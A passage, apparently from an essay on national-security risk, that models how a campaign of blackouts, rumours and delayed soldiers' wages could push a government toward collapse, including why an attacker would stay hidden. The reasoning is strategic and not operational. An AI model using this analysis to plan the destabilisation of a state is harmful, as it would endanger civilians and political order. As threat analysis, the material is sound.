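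One attack can also change several steps at once. A common formula in national security defines risk as threat multiplied by vulnerability and consequence, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) argues that AI may affect all three. Doubling each would raise risk eightfold. Similarly, a campaign that blacked out a capital, spread rumours of stolen fuel and delayed soldiers' wages would act on every step of the political chain.

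Other connections reduce the risk. If people know that a foreign enemy caused the outage, they may be less willing to protest, and soldiers may be less willing to desert in what looks like a war. If this halved the chances of both protest and defection in the starting case, the overall chance would fall to a quarter of its starting value, or one in 10,000. An attacker who wanted the government to fall would therefore try to stay hidden, but could not then offer relief in exchange for the leader's departure.

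The steps can also reinforce one another. Riots may prolong a short outage by keeping repair crews away from damaged equipment, and a government that sends its engineers to calm the angriest districts may leave the rest of the country dark. A quick repair has the opposite effect because it ends the outage before protesters and soldiers have decided what to do.
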